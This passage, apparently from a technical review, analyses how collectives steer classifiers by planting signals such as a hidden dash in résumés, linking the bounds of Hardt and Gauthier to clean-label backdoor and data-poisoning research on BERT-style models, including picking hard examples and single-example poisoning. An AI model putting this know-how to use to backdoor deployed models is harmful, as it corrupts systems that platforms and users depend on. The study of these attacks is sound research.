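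$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_0(x^*)}{P_0(g^{-1}(x^*))},$$

which is never larger, and averages over the signal set. The weight of each $x^*$ in the average is $P_0(g^{-1}(x^*))$, the share of people who would end up with that input by adding the signal. These weights cancel the denominators, and the remaining terms $P_0(x^*)$ add up to at most $\xi$, so

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-p}{p\alpha}\,\xi .$$

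The $p$ appears in the denominator because only members with the target label contribute altered examples. The factor $1-\alpha$ from the feature–label bound is missing because members with other labels who happen to use the signal still count against the collective.

### The positivity constant

The theorem requires the positivity constant $p$, a lower bound on the probability of the target label given any input, to be above zero. Suppose a certain kind of résumé always belongs to a database administrator. No member has such a résumé with the web-developer tag, so nobody submits a dashed version with that tag. If a few outsiders use the dash by accident on such résumés, all of their examples are tagged "database administrator", and an optimal classifier gives that answer. If nobody does, the training data contain no example of that dashed résumé, and the theory does not determine the classifier's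 answer. A group that can change labels avoids this problem because its own database administrators can submit dashed résumés with the web-developer tag.

The positivity constant can't be larger than the target label's overall frequency, since it is a minimum and the frequency is an average. About 11% of people in the résumé collection are database administrators, so $p \le 0.11$ for a collective that targets that label. The true value is probably far lower, because one résumé full of unrelated skills is enough to bring $p$ close to zero. If $p$ were above 0.5, the target label would already be the most likely one for every input, and no collective would be needed.

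Hardt and colleagues suggest restricting the analysis to a subset of inputs on which $p$ is larger and accepting a penalty for the rest. For example, suppose $p = 0.1$ on 95% of résumés and zero on the other 5%, with or without dashes. The bound then starts from 0.95 instead of 1. With $\xi = 0.001$, the collective needs 18% of the population to guarantee 90% success, and no collective can guarantee more than 95%.

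### How many more members does it take?

Solving the bound for $\alpha$ gives the critical mass:

$$\alpha^* \le \frac{(1-p)\,\xi}{(1-S^*)\,p} .$$

With $p = 0.1$, $\xi = 0.001$ and a target of 90% success, this is 9% of the population. A group that can change labels needs only 0.99%, assuming the worst suboptimality gap ($\Delta = 1$).

But most of the larger group does nothing. On a platform with 100,000 résumés, 9% is 9,000 people. If the target label has a probability of exactly 0.1 at every input, only 900 of them have it and add the signal. The altered data make up 0.9% of the total, compared with 0.99% when members can change labels. (Strictly, $p = 0.1$ limits $\Delta$ to 0.8, which lowers the figure for label changes to 0.79%.) Hardt and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their formulas. The figures are similar because about 90 people use the signal by accident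 and have another label, and a 90% guarantee takes ten altered examples for each of them.

In the idealised model, a randomly recruited group needs far more people if it cannot change labels, but it has to alter almost the same amount of data. The 8,100 members with other labels behave exactly like outsiders, so an organiser who could find 900 typical web developers wouldn't need them.

A collective that can't change labels depends on people who already have the label it wants. Here those people are web developers, and they may be hard to recruit. They have little reason to join because they already get the tag, and the dash would help only people who don't.

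### Moving other members out of the signal set

Gauthier and colleagues improve the strategy by giving the remaining members something to do. A member whose label is not the target changes her input to some $x_0$ outside the signal set. Nobody in the collective then submits the signal with a wrong label, so the only opposition comes from outsiders, and its weight falls from $P_0(x^*, y)$ to $(1-\alpha)P_0(x^*, y)$. Gauthier and colleagues' own bound doesn't use $p$. Put through Hardt and colleagues' proof, the same change gives

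$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}\,\xi .$$

The table compares the two versions on the platform with 100,000 résumés, for $\xi = 0.001$ and 90% success. It assumes that the target label's probability is exactly $p$ at every input.

| Positivity constant $p$ | Members, if those with other labels do nothing | Of these, members who add the signal | Members, if those with other labels leave the signal set |
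|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,330 | 700 | 2,280 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 900 | 8,260 |
| 0.03 | 32,300 | 970 | 24,400 |
| 0.01 | 99,000 | 990 | 49,700 |

The improvement is small for a small group because such a group includes few of the accidental users. It becomes large when $p$ is so low that the collective has to recruit a large part of the platform anyway.

How much members have to do depends on the choice of $x_0$. Gauthier and colleagues note that $x_0$ need not be the same for everyone, so a member whose input doesn't contain the signal can apparently submit it unchanged. In a group of 9,000 with $p = 0.1$, only about eight people would then have to act, by replacing an unusual dash with an ordinary one. But if $x_0$ is a single fixed input, 8,100 people have to submit the same résumé in place of their own. Few freelancers would agree to that if clients also read the résumés.

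A fixed $x_0$ does have the advantage of preserving the order of the labels on all other ordinary inputs, because every member leaves those inputs and each label's weight there shrinks by the same factor. Under Hardt and colleagues' version, only members with the target label move their examples away from ordinary inputs, which weakens that label wherever the signal is absent. If 51% of people with a certain plain résumé are web developers and 49% are software developers, a 9% collective cuts the web developers' weight to about 46%, and an optimal classifier switches to "software developer". Web developers who don't use the dash could thus lose their tag. None of the papers discusses this side effect, which would affect only résumés on which the labels are nearly tied.

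Gauthier and colleagues tested their version on a simulated platform that rates a million cars as excellent, good, average or poor. The signal was a detailed specification for an SUV, in which only the country of manufacture could vary, and just under 7% of cars already matched it. When members could change labels, a collective of just under 5% of participants was enough for any target. When they couldn't, and the target was "average" or "poor", only a collective with a majority of participants seems to have had much effect. A hidden dash should do much better, because this signal was common and both labels were rare among the cars that had it.

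### When the classifier is only nearly optimal

Hardt and colleagues' theorem for $\varepsilon$-suboptimal classifiers makes the feature-only strategy look fragile. It requires $p$ to exceed $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, so with $p = 0.1$ the guarantee disappears once $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.09. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the critical mass for 90% success rises from 9% to about 20%. For a group that can change labels, the same $\varepsilon$ raises it only from 0.99% to 1.1%.

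Most of this penalty comes from a loose step in the proof. The target label has to lead by a margin $m$ times the total weight at $x^*$. The published condition corresponds to a total that includes every member whose input could turn into $x^*$, although only those with the target label actually submit it. Let $T$ be the target label's true weight at $x^*$ and $O$ the combined weight of all other labels. The target label wins if $T - O > m(T + O)$, which gives

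$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1+m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p\alpha}\,\xi .$$

This bound is not in the published papers. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it gives a critical mass of 10% if the label probabilities differ by contamination ($m = \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$) and 11% if they differ by total variation ($m = 2\varepsilon$). A slightly imperfect classifier therefore weakens this strategy by about the same proportion as the feature–label strategy.

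### Clean-label backdoors

Security researchers call the same technique a clean-label backdoor. The attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes examples from other classes and relabels them. Unlike a collective that cannot change labels, these attackers could, but they prefer clean labels because an inspector might notice false ones. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech", which would look suspicious to anyone who read it.

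Experiments with trained models contradict the idealised result that a group needs about the same amount of altered data whether or not it can change labels. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the simplest clean-label attack on images, which adds a standard trigger only to pictures from the target class. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class. In Hardt and colleagues' résumé experiments, a group that changed only the text needed to alter a few hundred résumés, compared with fewer than a hundred when it changed the labels too.

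Correctly labelled examples teach the signal weakly because the rest of the input already predicts the label. A web developer's résumé mentions JavaScript and page layouts, and a model can predict the tag from those words without using the dash. With the usual training loss (cross-entropy), an example pushes up the score of its own label, partly by raising the weight on the dash. The strength of this push is one minus the probability that the model currently gives that label. If the ordinary words already bring "web developer" to 95%, the strength is 0.05. If a database administrator's résumé is tagged "web developer" and the model gives that tag 5%, the strength is 0.95, nineteen times as much.

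The examples are also ambiguous because the dash and the words on a typical web developer's résumé indicate the same tag. The training data therefore don't show which one the classifier should follow when they conflict. On a database administrator's résumé, the collective needs it to follow the dash over the words. Neither the feature-only theorem nor the feature–label theorem accounts for this competing evidence.

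### Choosing which examples to alter

An attacker who cannot change labels can compensate by altering the examples that are hardest for the model to classify. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) illustrates this with the target label "airplane". If labels must stay correct, the best pictures to alter are the airplanes that look least like airplanes, because their ordinary airplane features interfere least with the trigger. If the attacker can change labels, pictures of cats relabelled as airplanes work better, because almost nothing in a cat's appearance helps the model predict "airplane", so it relies on the trigger.

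Kirci and Gursoy tested the idea on text. They used two collections of film reviews (IMDB and SST2) and one of online comments (HateSpeech), four types of model, and four triggers: a fixed sentence, rare words such as "cf", a Biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. In each of the 48 combinations, they altered 2% of the training data, always within the target class. Their success rate counts only texts whose true label is not the target, which makes it stricter than $S$. It averaged 42% when they chose the examples at random, and 68% when they first trained a substitute model and altered the examples it rated least likely to have the target label.

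Individual results varied very widely around the averages. With random selection and the language model BERT, the rare words succeeded on 96% of texts in HateSpeech and 93% in SST2, but on only 6.5% in IMDB. IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as the texts in the other collections, which may give a model more ordinary evidence for the label. Choosing the hardest examples raised the IMDB figure to 94% for BERT, but left it at about 5% for RoBERTa, a related model.

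Some of the average gain also seems to come from failed training. In six of the runs with random selection, the success rate was zero and the accuracy on clean text was exactly 86.0% on HateSpeech or 49.9% on SST2, as if the model gave every text the same label. Without the seven combinations in which either method had such a run, the averages are about 49% and 69%, which is a smaller but still substantial advantage.

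Altering more data helped as well. Kirci and Gursoy varied the share of data they altered from 0.5% to 10%, using the Biblical style and the hardest examples. Success on HateSpeech rose from zero to about 60%, while success on IMDB was already close to 100% when they altered only 1% or 2% of the data.

Selecting hard examples has much the same effect on a trained model as a positive $p$ has in the theorem. Both rely on examples that have the target label even though the rest of the input suggests a different one. Hardt and colleagues' test fits this explanation, because their text-only strategy was more successful when some labels were randomised, which creates more such examples. Some of the hardest examples in a real dataset may be mislabelled, and altering those comes close to a dirty-label attack.

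This selection would be harder for a collective, whose members see only their own data, than for Kirci and Gursoy's attacker, who can read the entire training set and train the substitute model on it. Members could pool their data, train a rougher substitute, and ask the web developers whose résumés look least like a web developer's to add the dash first. A better signal might also reduce the need for selection. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label image attack whose trigger comes from a fixed formula, and its results suggest that a strong attack needs neither a substitute model nor computationally intensive optimisation of the trigger. The attacker still has to control a subset of the target-class examples.

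## How well do the bounds predict what trained models do?

The theorems assume a platform that knows the exact distribution of its data and classifies almost perfectly. Real models learn from a limited sample and generalise in ways the theorems don't account for. Hardt and colleagues tested whether small groups can still steer such models by training a language model on altered résumés more than 2,000 times, varying the size of the collective, the target label and the details of the signal.

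### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues split 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform into 25,000 for training and 4,783 for testing. The model predicts from a résumé's text which of ten software and IT skills the person has. They used DistilBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT that was pretrained on general text, and trained it on the résumés for five passes, by which point it had stopped improving. About 97% of its yes-or-no decisions about individual skills were correct. It found 89% of the skills that people had, and 94% of the skills it predicted were right. Larger models were no more accurate.

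Before training, the researchers removed the first 20 words of every résumé, because the creators of the collection had taken the skill labels from the opening lines and a model could have read the answers there. Removing these words makes the task more realistic, but it may also make it easier for the collective to steer the classifier. If résumés on a real platform begin with the words "database administrator", the collective's dash has to outweigh that evidence too.

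In each run, a random part of the training data served as the collective's data, with a small dash inserted after every twentieth word. After training, the researchers inserted the dash into every test résumé and counted how often the target label appeared anywhere among the predicted skills and how often it was the model's top prediction. The theory gives each person only one label, so the top-prediction rate is the closer match to the success rate $S$.

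When members changed both their text and their labels, they consistently controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data (fewer than 125 résumés, or fewer than 100 according to the paper's introduction).

### What the theorem says about an unused symbol

The dash never appears in the original résumés, so $\xi = 0$. The theorem therefore guarantees that a collective of any size will succeed completely, even if the classifier is only approximately optimal.

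The experiment therefore can't confirm the formula that links critical mass to rarity. It measures how many examples a real learning algorithm needs before the signal determines its predictions, a number the theorem takes as given. The result, roughly a hundred, supports the practical claim that a very small group can succeed, but $\alpha$, $\xi$ and $\Delta$ aren't enough to calculate it.

Hardt and colleagues describe the match between their theory and experiments as striking. That seems fair for the general pattern, in which a group needs few members when its signal is rare and more when it can't change labels. But their experiments don't compare signals of different rarity, such as symbols that already occur in 0.1%, 1% and 5% of résumés, so they don't test the formula's prediction that the critical mass rises in proportion to how common the signal already is.

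The experiments varied the spacing of the dash from every 10 words to every 50, so a 500-word résumé would contain from 50 dashes down to 10. With "web developer" as the target, the spacing made little difference to either strategy. The theory predicts this result, because $\xi$ depends on how many outsiders use the signal, not on how often a member repeats it. A real model might well have needed more repetition, so the result is useful to a group that wants to keep its signal inconspicuous. But outsiders didn't use the dash at any of these spacings, so $\xi$ was zero throughout and the test provides no evidence about more common signals.

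### When members change only the text

For the text-only strategy, the researchers altered a share of the résumés that already had the target label. The target label reliably entered the list of predicted skills once they had altered about 10% of its class. The three classes differ in size, so 10% is a very different number of people in each.

| Target label | Share of résumés with this label | Altered share of all training data at the threshold | Approximate number of altered résumés |
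|---|---|---|---|
| Database administrator | 11% | 1% | 250 |
| Web developer | 23% | 2% | 500 |
| Software developer | 50% | 5% | 1,250 |

The paper's introduction puts the threshold at a few hundred résumés, which fits the first two labels but not the third. In the model's terms, each row corresponds to a randomly recruited collective of about 10% of the platform, in which only members with the target label act.

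The top prediction was harder to control. The text-only strategy did not succeed consistently, even in runs with up to 40% of the class altered. A database administrator who added the dash could expect "web developer" to appear among her predicted skills, but "database administrator" might still come first. That would be enough on a platform that shows clients every predicted skill, but she would gain little on one that sorts people by their main skill.

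Hardt and colleagues suspected that the positivity constant $p$ was too small, since the feature-only theorem gives no guarantee when $p$ is zero. They tested this by randomising up to about 30% of the training labels, so that every kind of résumé had some chance of being labelled "web developer". Even a little randomisation greatly increased the collective's control over the top prediction.

The result agrees with the theorem, but randomising labels also makes ordinary words less reliable as evidence, so the dash competes with weaker signals. Hardt and colleagues give this explanation and suggest that collectives are especially powerful when data contain many weak signals instead of a few strong ones.

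Randomisation also gives the collective some examples with wrong labels. Suppose 30% of people get a random skill, with all ten equally likely, and the collective then adds the dash to 10% of the résumés labelled "web developer". Of its roughly 480 altered résumés, about 58 belong to people who aren't web developers. With 10% of labels randomised, there would be about 19. These examples teach the model the same thing as examples from the feature–label strategy, which needed fewer than 100 for near-perfect success, so the test can't show whether randomisation helps in the way the theorem describes. More passes through the data made both strategies more successful, as the theory would suggest if longer training brings the classifier closer to optimal.

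### How a group can estimate its chances

A real collective has to decide whether to act before it can observe any of this. The finite-sample bound of Gauthier and colleagues lets $n$ members on a platform with $N$ people calculate a guaranteed success rate from their pooled, unaltered data. The members also have to know $N$, which the researchers consider a weak assumption because platforms often publish such figures.

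For each input $x$ in the signal set, the members calculate two numbers. The first, $\hat P^*(x)$, is the share of their altered examples that have exactly this input. The second is the lead of the strongest rival label in their unaltered data:

$$\hat L_x = \max_{y \ne y^*} \hat P_0(x,y) - \hat P_0(x,y^*).$$

This lead is a share of all examples, not just of those with input $x$. It is therefore small if $x$ is rare, and negative if the target label is already ahead. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the success rate on a test set of $N_{\text{test}}$ people is then at least

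$$\Pr_{x \sim \hat P^*}\left[\frac{n}{N}\Big(\hat P^*(x) - 2R(n)\Big) - \frac{N-n}{N}\Big(\hat L_x + 2R(n) + 2R(N-n)\Big) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} > 0\right] - R(n) - R(N_{\text{test}}).$$

The condition inside the square brackets decides whether the group can count on winning at input $x$. Its three parts are:

- **The members' weight at $x$.** The more members end up with this input, the larger the first part. The deduction of $2R(n)$ allows for the possibility that the pooled sample makes the input look more common among members than it really is.
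- **The opposition from outsiders.** The members can't see outsiders' data, so they use their own unaltered data as a substitute. This relies on the neutrality assumption. The error terms cover the difference between the members' sample and the base distribution, and between the base distribution and the outsiders who are actually in the training set.
- **The margin for an imperfect classifier.** This is the same $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ as before, and with suboptimality defined by total variation it should be $2\varepsilon$.

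The probability in front of the brackets is the share of altered examples whose inputs pass the test. If 60% of these examples have inputs that pass, the group can count on about 60% success. The last two deductions allow for error in estimating this share from $n$ members and in measuring success on a limited number of people.

All the error terms come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $k$ independent observations between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. Here

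$$R(k) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\tilde\delta)}{2k}}, \qquad \tilde\delta = \frac{\delta}{2 + 2|X^*| + 2|X^*||Y|},$$

where $|X^*|$ is the number of inputs in the signal set and $|Y|$ the number of labels. The group makes many estimates, and the guarantee requires all of them to be accurate at once. The permitted probability of error, $\delta$, is therefore divided among them. A larger signal set means more estimates and a slightly larger error for each. To halve an error term, a group needs four times as many observations.

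### Why success rises in steps

With unlimited data and an optimal classifier, the error terms and the margin disappear. The condition for winning at input $x$ then becomes

$$\frac{n}{N} > \frac{L_x}{P^*(x) + L_x}.$$

The right side is the input's threshold, the size at which the collective overcomes that input's resistance. The success rate jumps by $P^*(x)$ at this size and then stays flat until the next threshold, so a graph of success against size looks like a staircase.

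Hardt and colleagues fitted smooth S-shaped curves to their résumé results. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a staircase resembles such a curve if its steps are close together. Something similar may happen with résumés. Some contain much stronger evidence for the person's real occupation than others, so the model may need more altered examples before the dash outweighs the other words in those résumés. A staircase can't be the literal explanation, since hardly any two résumés are identical and the model isn't counting labels for each text.

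### The simulated car platform

Gauthier and colleagues tested their bound on the simulated car-rating platform. They generated three million cars with 18 features each, then drew a million for training and 100,000 for testing. In their main scenario, a group campaigning against SUVs targets the rating "poor". Its members keep only their own car's country of manufacture, so the signal set contains five inputs, one for each country.

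With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound indicates that the group needs about 10% of the platform to have a significant influence. In the simulation, just under 5% was enough, except for the target "excellent", which needed no planting because it was already the most common rating for all five inputs.

Gauthier and colleagues publish label counts that can be used to trace the source of the difference. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, takes "poor" as the target and assumes that each country is as common among all cars as it is within the signal set.

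| Country of manufacture | Share of altered cars | Lead of the strongest rival, as a share of all cars | Collective size that actually wins | Collective size at which the bound guarantees a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 44% | 1.78% | 3.9% | 7.6% |
| C4 | 14% | 0.29% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| C1, C2 and C5 (each) | 14% | 0.57% | 3.9% | 13.3% |

The true success rate should therefore jump from zero to 14% when the collective reaches 2.0% of the platform, and to 100% at around 3.9%. This fits the reported result of just under 5%. The guaranteed rate rises to roughly 43% at 7.6%, 57% at 12.0% and 99% at 13.3%.

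A group of 100,000 members, or 10% of the platform, shows how the error terms cause the delay. For cars from C1, the members' weight is 1.39% of the training data and the outsiders' lead is 0.51%, so the members win easily. But the error terms reduce the members' guaranteed weight to 1.28% and raise the possible opposition to 1.92%, so the bound doesn't count C1 as a win. Cars from C3 pass the test because they are three times as common. The error terms are the same size for every input, so they matter least where the members' weight is large. This is why the bound guarantees a win for C3 first, even though C4 has the lowest real threshold.

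Hoeffding's inequality overstates the uncertainty for rare events. With 100,000 members, $R(n)$ is about 0.59 percentage points, even for a label that occurs in only 0.6% of examples. A calculation from the standard error would give about 0.08 points at the same confidence level. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality can be loose in such cases and suggest Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for variance. A tighter inequality would close much of the gap without changing the model of the platform.

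The simpler theorem of Hardt and colleagues does worse here, although it has no error terms. The signal set contains 7.0% of ordinary cars, so $\xi = 0.070$, and $\Delta$ is about 0.58. With these values, the theorem requires a collective of 29% for 90% success, more than seven times the real threshold of 3.9%. When the signal is common, most of the bound's looseness comes from replacing the yes-or-no outcome at each input with a straight line.

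The margin for imperfect classifiers would also make a large difference. If $\varepsilon$ were 1%, the size required for C1 would rise from 3.9% to 10.9%, even with unlimited data. With the corrected margin of $2\varepsilon$, it would be 17.7%. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero is reasonable in a simulation where each of the five inputs occurs thousands of times and a platform can count labels. But for the same reason, the car experiment mainly tests the group's statistics and provides little evidence about whether a model can learn a signal from inputs it has never seen.

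### A better guarantee and a larger effect

Gauthier and colleagues also compared platforms with 500,000, one million and two million people. A collective making up the same fraction of people got a better guarantee on the larger platforms. They conclude that platforms with many users may be more exposed to collective action.

This conclusion mixes two claims. On a larger platform, the same fraction contains more members, who can estimate their chances more accurately. But their altered data don't have any more influence on the classifier. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the size at which the group is guaranteed nearly complete success with the target "poor" falls as the platform grows:

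| People on the platform | Size that guarantees nearly complete success | Size that actually achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| 2,000,000 | 11.1% | 3.9% |

Members who plant a signal do the same thing whatever their estimates show. They can learn from better estimates that the plan will work, which may help an organiser recruit people who are worried about the risk. For "excellent", for example, success was already 100% without any members, but the bound could not guarantee it to a small group.

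Having more members can help substantially when the strategy depends on an estimate. Gauthier and colleagues consider a group that wants to replace the rating "excellent" with any other rating, which they call unplanting a signal. For each of the five inputs, the group should choose the most common of the other ratings, because that rating needs the least help to become the classifier's prediction. In their simulation, the group used data from 2,000 members to make this choice. With too few members, it may pick the wrong rating and waste some of its influence. The bound again suggested a collective of around 10%, but about 3% was enough in practice.

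### Applying the finite-sample bound to résumés

The résumé experiment is a harder test for the finite-sample bound, because a collective of 100 people can estimate very little. The most favourable simplification is to treat every résumé with the dash as the same input, one that no outsider submits. Even with this simplification, given ten labels, $\delta = 0.05$, an optimal classifier and 25,000 people in the training data, the bound guarantees nothing until the collective has about 2,350 members, at which point it guarantees about 94% success.

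Without the simplification, the bound gives no guarantee at any size, because each dashed résumé is then a separate input that accounts for one example in 25,000, a share far too small to exceed the error terms.

The original theorem guarantees success with a single résumé and the finite-sample bound requires about 2,350, but the trained model needed roughly 100. Neither calculation accounts for how many examples a neural network needs to learn a new feature, and that number determines the critical mass when nobody else uses the signal.

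Battiloro and colleagues extend the finite-sample bound to several collectives and report that their version holds for classifiers trained on altered synthetic data and US Census data. This check could have exposed guarantees that were too high because of an invalid assumption. But a lower bound holds whenever the real success rate is above it, so a very low bound can pass the check without predicting that rate closely.

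### Simple image classifiers

A signal can also be planted in classifiers much simpler than a neural network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) tested a logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. The first two separate the classes by adding up weighted pixel values, while the random forest combines the votes of 100 decision trees. Khan and Abusaqer trained each method on 8,000 images from each of two standard collections of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing).

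The signal was a white three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom-right corner. Khan and Abusaqer added it to 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images, all from classes other than the target, and gave these images the target label. They then added the square to test images from classes other than the target. Across all 18 combinations of model, image collection and share of training images altered, the models gave the target label to between 96.7% and 100% of these test images. The lowest figure was for logistic regression on the clothing images, with 5% of the training images altered.

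The models still worked on ordinary images. On digits, accuracy never changed by more than 1.2 percentage points. The largest loss was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine on clothing with 20% of the images altered. Khan and Abusaqer also replaced labels at random without adding a signal. With 20% of labels wrong, logistic regression's accuracy on digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. It was 89.8% when the same share of images had the square and the target label. This supports the prediction that a planted signal has little effect on how a model classifies ordinary inputs, even if the model generalises from one input to another.

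A classifier can learn the signal without being good at its main task. The support vector machine labelled only 76.7% of clothing images correctly before any alteration, but the square controlled its output more than 99% of the time.

The tests don't show how small a group could succeed, because the lowest share tested was 5%, or about 400 images. That is ten times the share that was enough in the résumé experiment. Each class has about 800 images, so at 20% the altered images outnumber the genuine members of the target class by two to one. A white corner is probably very rare in both collections, in which case the theorem predicts success at far lower shares. Khan and Abusaqer also used a single random seed, so the small differences between the models may be due to chance.

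### From stored datasets to a platform

None of these experiments took place on a live platform. Hardt and colleagues altered an existing collection of résumés, Gauthier and colleagues generated their car data, and Khan and Abusaqer used standard research images. The language results also depend heavily on one résumé collection. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes later experiments with 20,000 training résumés, but those résumés come from the same source, and the experiments use the same DistilBERT model.

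Choosing the altered résumés at random makes the neutrality assumption true by design, whereas real volunteers may differ from the rest of the platform. The simulation also assumes that every participating member remembers to use the dash and that all their data reach the model. A platform might replace unusual punctuation before training, which would remove the signal. It might also predict skills partly from completed jobs and client reviews, which members can't easily change.

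These differences affect the numbers more than the mechanism. A hundred examples were enough for DistilBERT when the symbol was otherwise unused, no job titles appeared at the top of the page, and everyone cooperated fully. An organiser would have to allow for losses wherever these conditions didn't hold, and no published bound shows how large those losses would be.

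## Does the share or the number of altered examples decide success?

In the population theorem, a group's guarantee of success depends on its share of the platform, but any share above zero is enough if nobody else uses the signal. The résumé classifier, however, needed roughly 100 altered examples to learn its signal, a dash that no outsider used, so outsiders' use of the signal can't be the only limit on a group's success.

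Whether success depends on the share or the number of altered examples matters most on big platforms. If success requires a fixed share of the data, say 0.4%, a group needs 100 people when the platform trains on 25,000 examples and 40,000 people when it trains on ten million. If success requires a fixed number, 100 people are enough in both cases.

### Room for an extra rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study how the type of classifier the platform uses limits the attack. They assume two labels, a correct classifier $h^*$ that the platform could in principle find, and a learning algorithm that picks whichever classifier makes the fewest training errors. An attacker takes examples without the target label, adds a signal that doesn't change their correct label, and gives them the target label.

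The central quantity is memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs on which this type of classifier can give any combination of labels while still agreeing with $h^*$ on ordinary data with probability 1. If the capacity is zero for the sets of inputs that the available signals produce, no attack can succeed in this framework, but if it is at least one, some signal works.

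A linear classifier can get spare capacity from features that ordinary data never use. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses a label according to whether the total is positive. If one feature counts the unusual dash, the count is zero in every ordinary résumé, so the dash's weight doesn't affect ordinary predictions and only the altered examples determine it. In general, if inputs have $d$ features but ordinary data occupy only $s$ dimensions, the spare capacity is at least $d-s$. Thousands of tokens in the résumé model's vocabulary never occur in the résumés, so a linear classifier with one weight per token would have room for thousands of planted signals at once.

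Capacity can also be zero. For example, ordinary data might fill a disc, with a straight line through the centre separating the two labels. Any other line through the centre mislabels a wedge of that data, so a classifier restricted to such lines can't learn anything extra without making mistakes on ordinary data.

When there is spare capacity, Manoj and Blum prove that the attacker succeeds with a number of altered examples of order

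$$m \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(\mathrm{VC} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the failure rate that the attacker accepts on inputs with the signal, and $\delta$ is the chance of an unlucky sample. The VC dimension measures a classifier type's flexibility as the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the amount of ordinary data.

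The number of ordinary examples does not affect whether the attack succeeds. Spare capacity ensures that some classifier fits both the ordinary and the altered examples perfectly, so the learning algorithm returns one with no training errors. The altered examples are a random sample of inputs with the signal, and a classifier that gives the target label to every example in a large enough sample will also give it to nearly all new inputs with the signal.

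The formula is a poor guide to the actual number. A linear classifier with one weight for each of the 30,522 tokens has a VC dimension of about 30,500, so for a 10% failure rate the formula gives roughly 300,000 altered examples before any constant factor. That is twelve times the size of the résumé training set. The formula also assumes that the classifier fits its training data perfectly. Real labels are noisy, so a real classifier makes some training errors, and it could make them on the altered examples.

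### Directions that ordinary data hardly use

Manoj and Blum's condition either holds or fails, because it requires the signal to lie where ordinary data have probability zero. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies a gradual version. Each input is a list of numbers, and the signal is a fixed shift added to it. As in the collective-action model, the training distribution is a mixture of ordinary and altered data. How well the attack works depends on the share of altered data, the direction and size of the shift, and the distribution of ordinary data.

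For a shift of a given size, the best direction is the one in which the density of ordinary data falls fastest. If the data follow a normal distribution, this is the direction with the smallest variance. As in the population theorem, the signal works better when there are fewer outsiders relative to members among the altered data. The table gives the ratio of outsiders to members at the centre of the altered data for a collective that makes up 1% of the population and shifts its inputs by 3 units.

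| Standard deviation of ordinary data in the signal's direction | Size of the shift in standard deviations | Outsiders per member |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 60 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.0000015 |

A shift of the same size can leave the altered examples among many ordinary ones in one direction and among almost none in another. If ordinary data do not vary in some direction, Wang and colleagues find that an arbitrarily small shift can succeed. Their definition of success is generous, though, because it requires only that, as the dataset grows, the error on inputs with the signal stays within some constant multiple of a clean model's error, and that constant can be large.

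Their guarantee appears to depend on the share. Let $r$ be the classifier's average error over the whole training distribution. Since the altered data make up a share $\rho$ of that distribution, its average error on them can be as high as $r/\rho$. With $r = 0.1\%$, the error on inputs with the signal is at most 10% if $\rho = 1\%$, but could be 100% if $\rho = 0.1\%$.

But $r$ also shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose there are $n$ examples in total, $m$ of them altered, and the error falls as $c/n$ for some constant $c$, as it does in the standard theory when a perfect classifier exists. Then

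$$\frac{r}{\rho} = \frac{c/n}{m/n} = \frac{c}{m},$$

and only the number of altered examples matters. With noisy labels, the standard guarantee falls more slowly, as $c/\sqrt{n}$, which gives $c\sqrt{n}/m$. A dataset a hundred times larger then requires ten times as many altered examples, although their share is ten times smaller. This calculation simplifies the bound, which has further terms, but it shows that a rule based purely on number is an ideal case even in theory.

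### Can a single example be enough?

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one altered example can plant a signal, even if the attacker has seen none of the other training data. The example's norm, which is its length as a vector of numbers, may have to be very large.

Their main proof concerns a linear classifier with weights $f$ and labels $+1$ and $-1$, which training chooses to minimise

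$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C\sum_{(x,y)} \max\left(0,\; 1 - y f^\top x\right).$$

The first term penalises large weights. The second adds up the errors, and $C$ sets how much they count relative to the penalty. An example adds nothing to the second term once the classifier gives its label with a score of at least 1.

Suppose that training ended with a score below 1 for the altered example, which has length $r$ and the target label $+1$. Three forces would act on the weights in this example's direction:

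- The altered example pushes them up with strength $Cr^2$.
- The penalty on large weights pushes back with a strength of less than 1.
- The $n$ ordinary examples push back with a combined strength of at most $Cn\tau R r$, where $R$ is the length of the longest ordinary example and $\tau$ measures how closely any of them lines up with the altered one. At $\tau = 0$, they are all at right angles to it.

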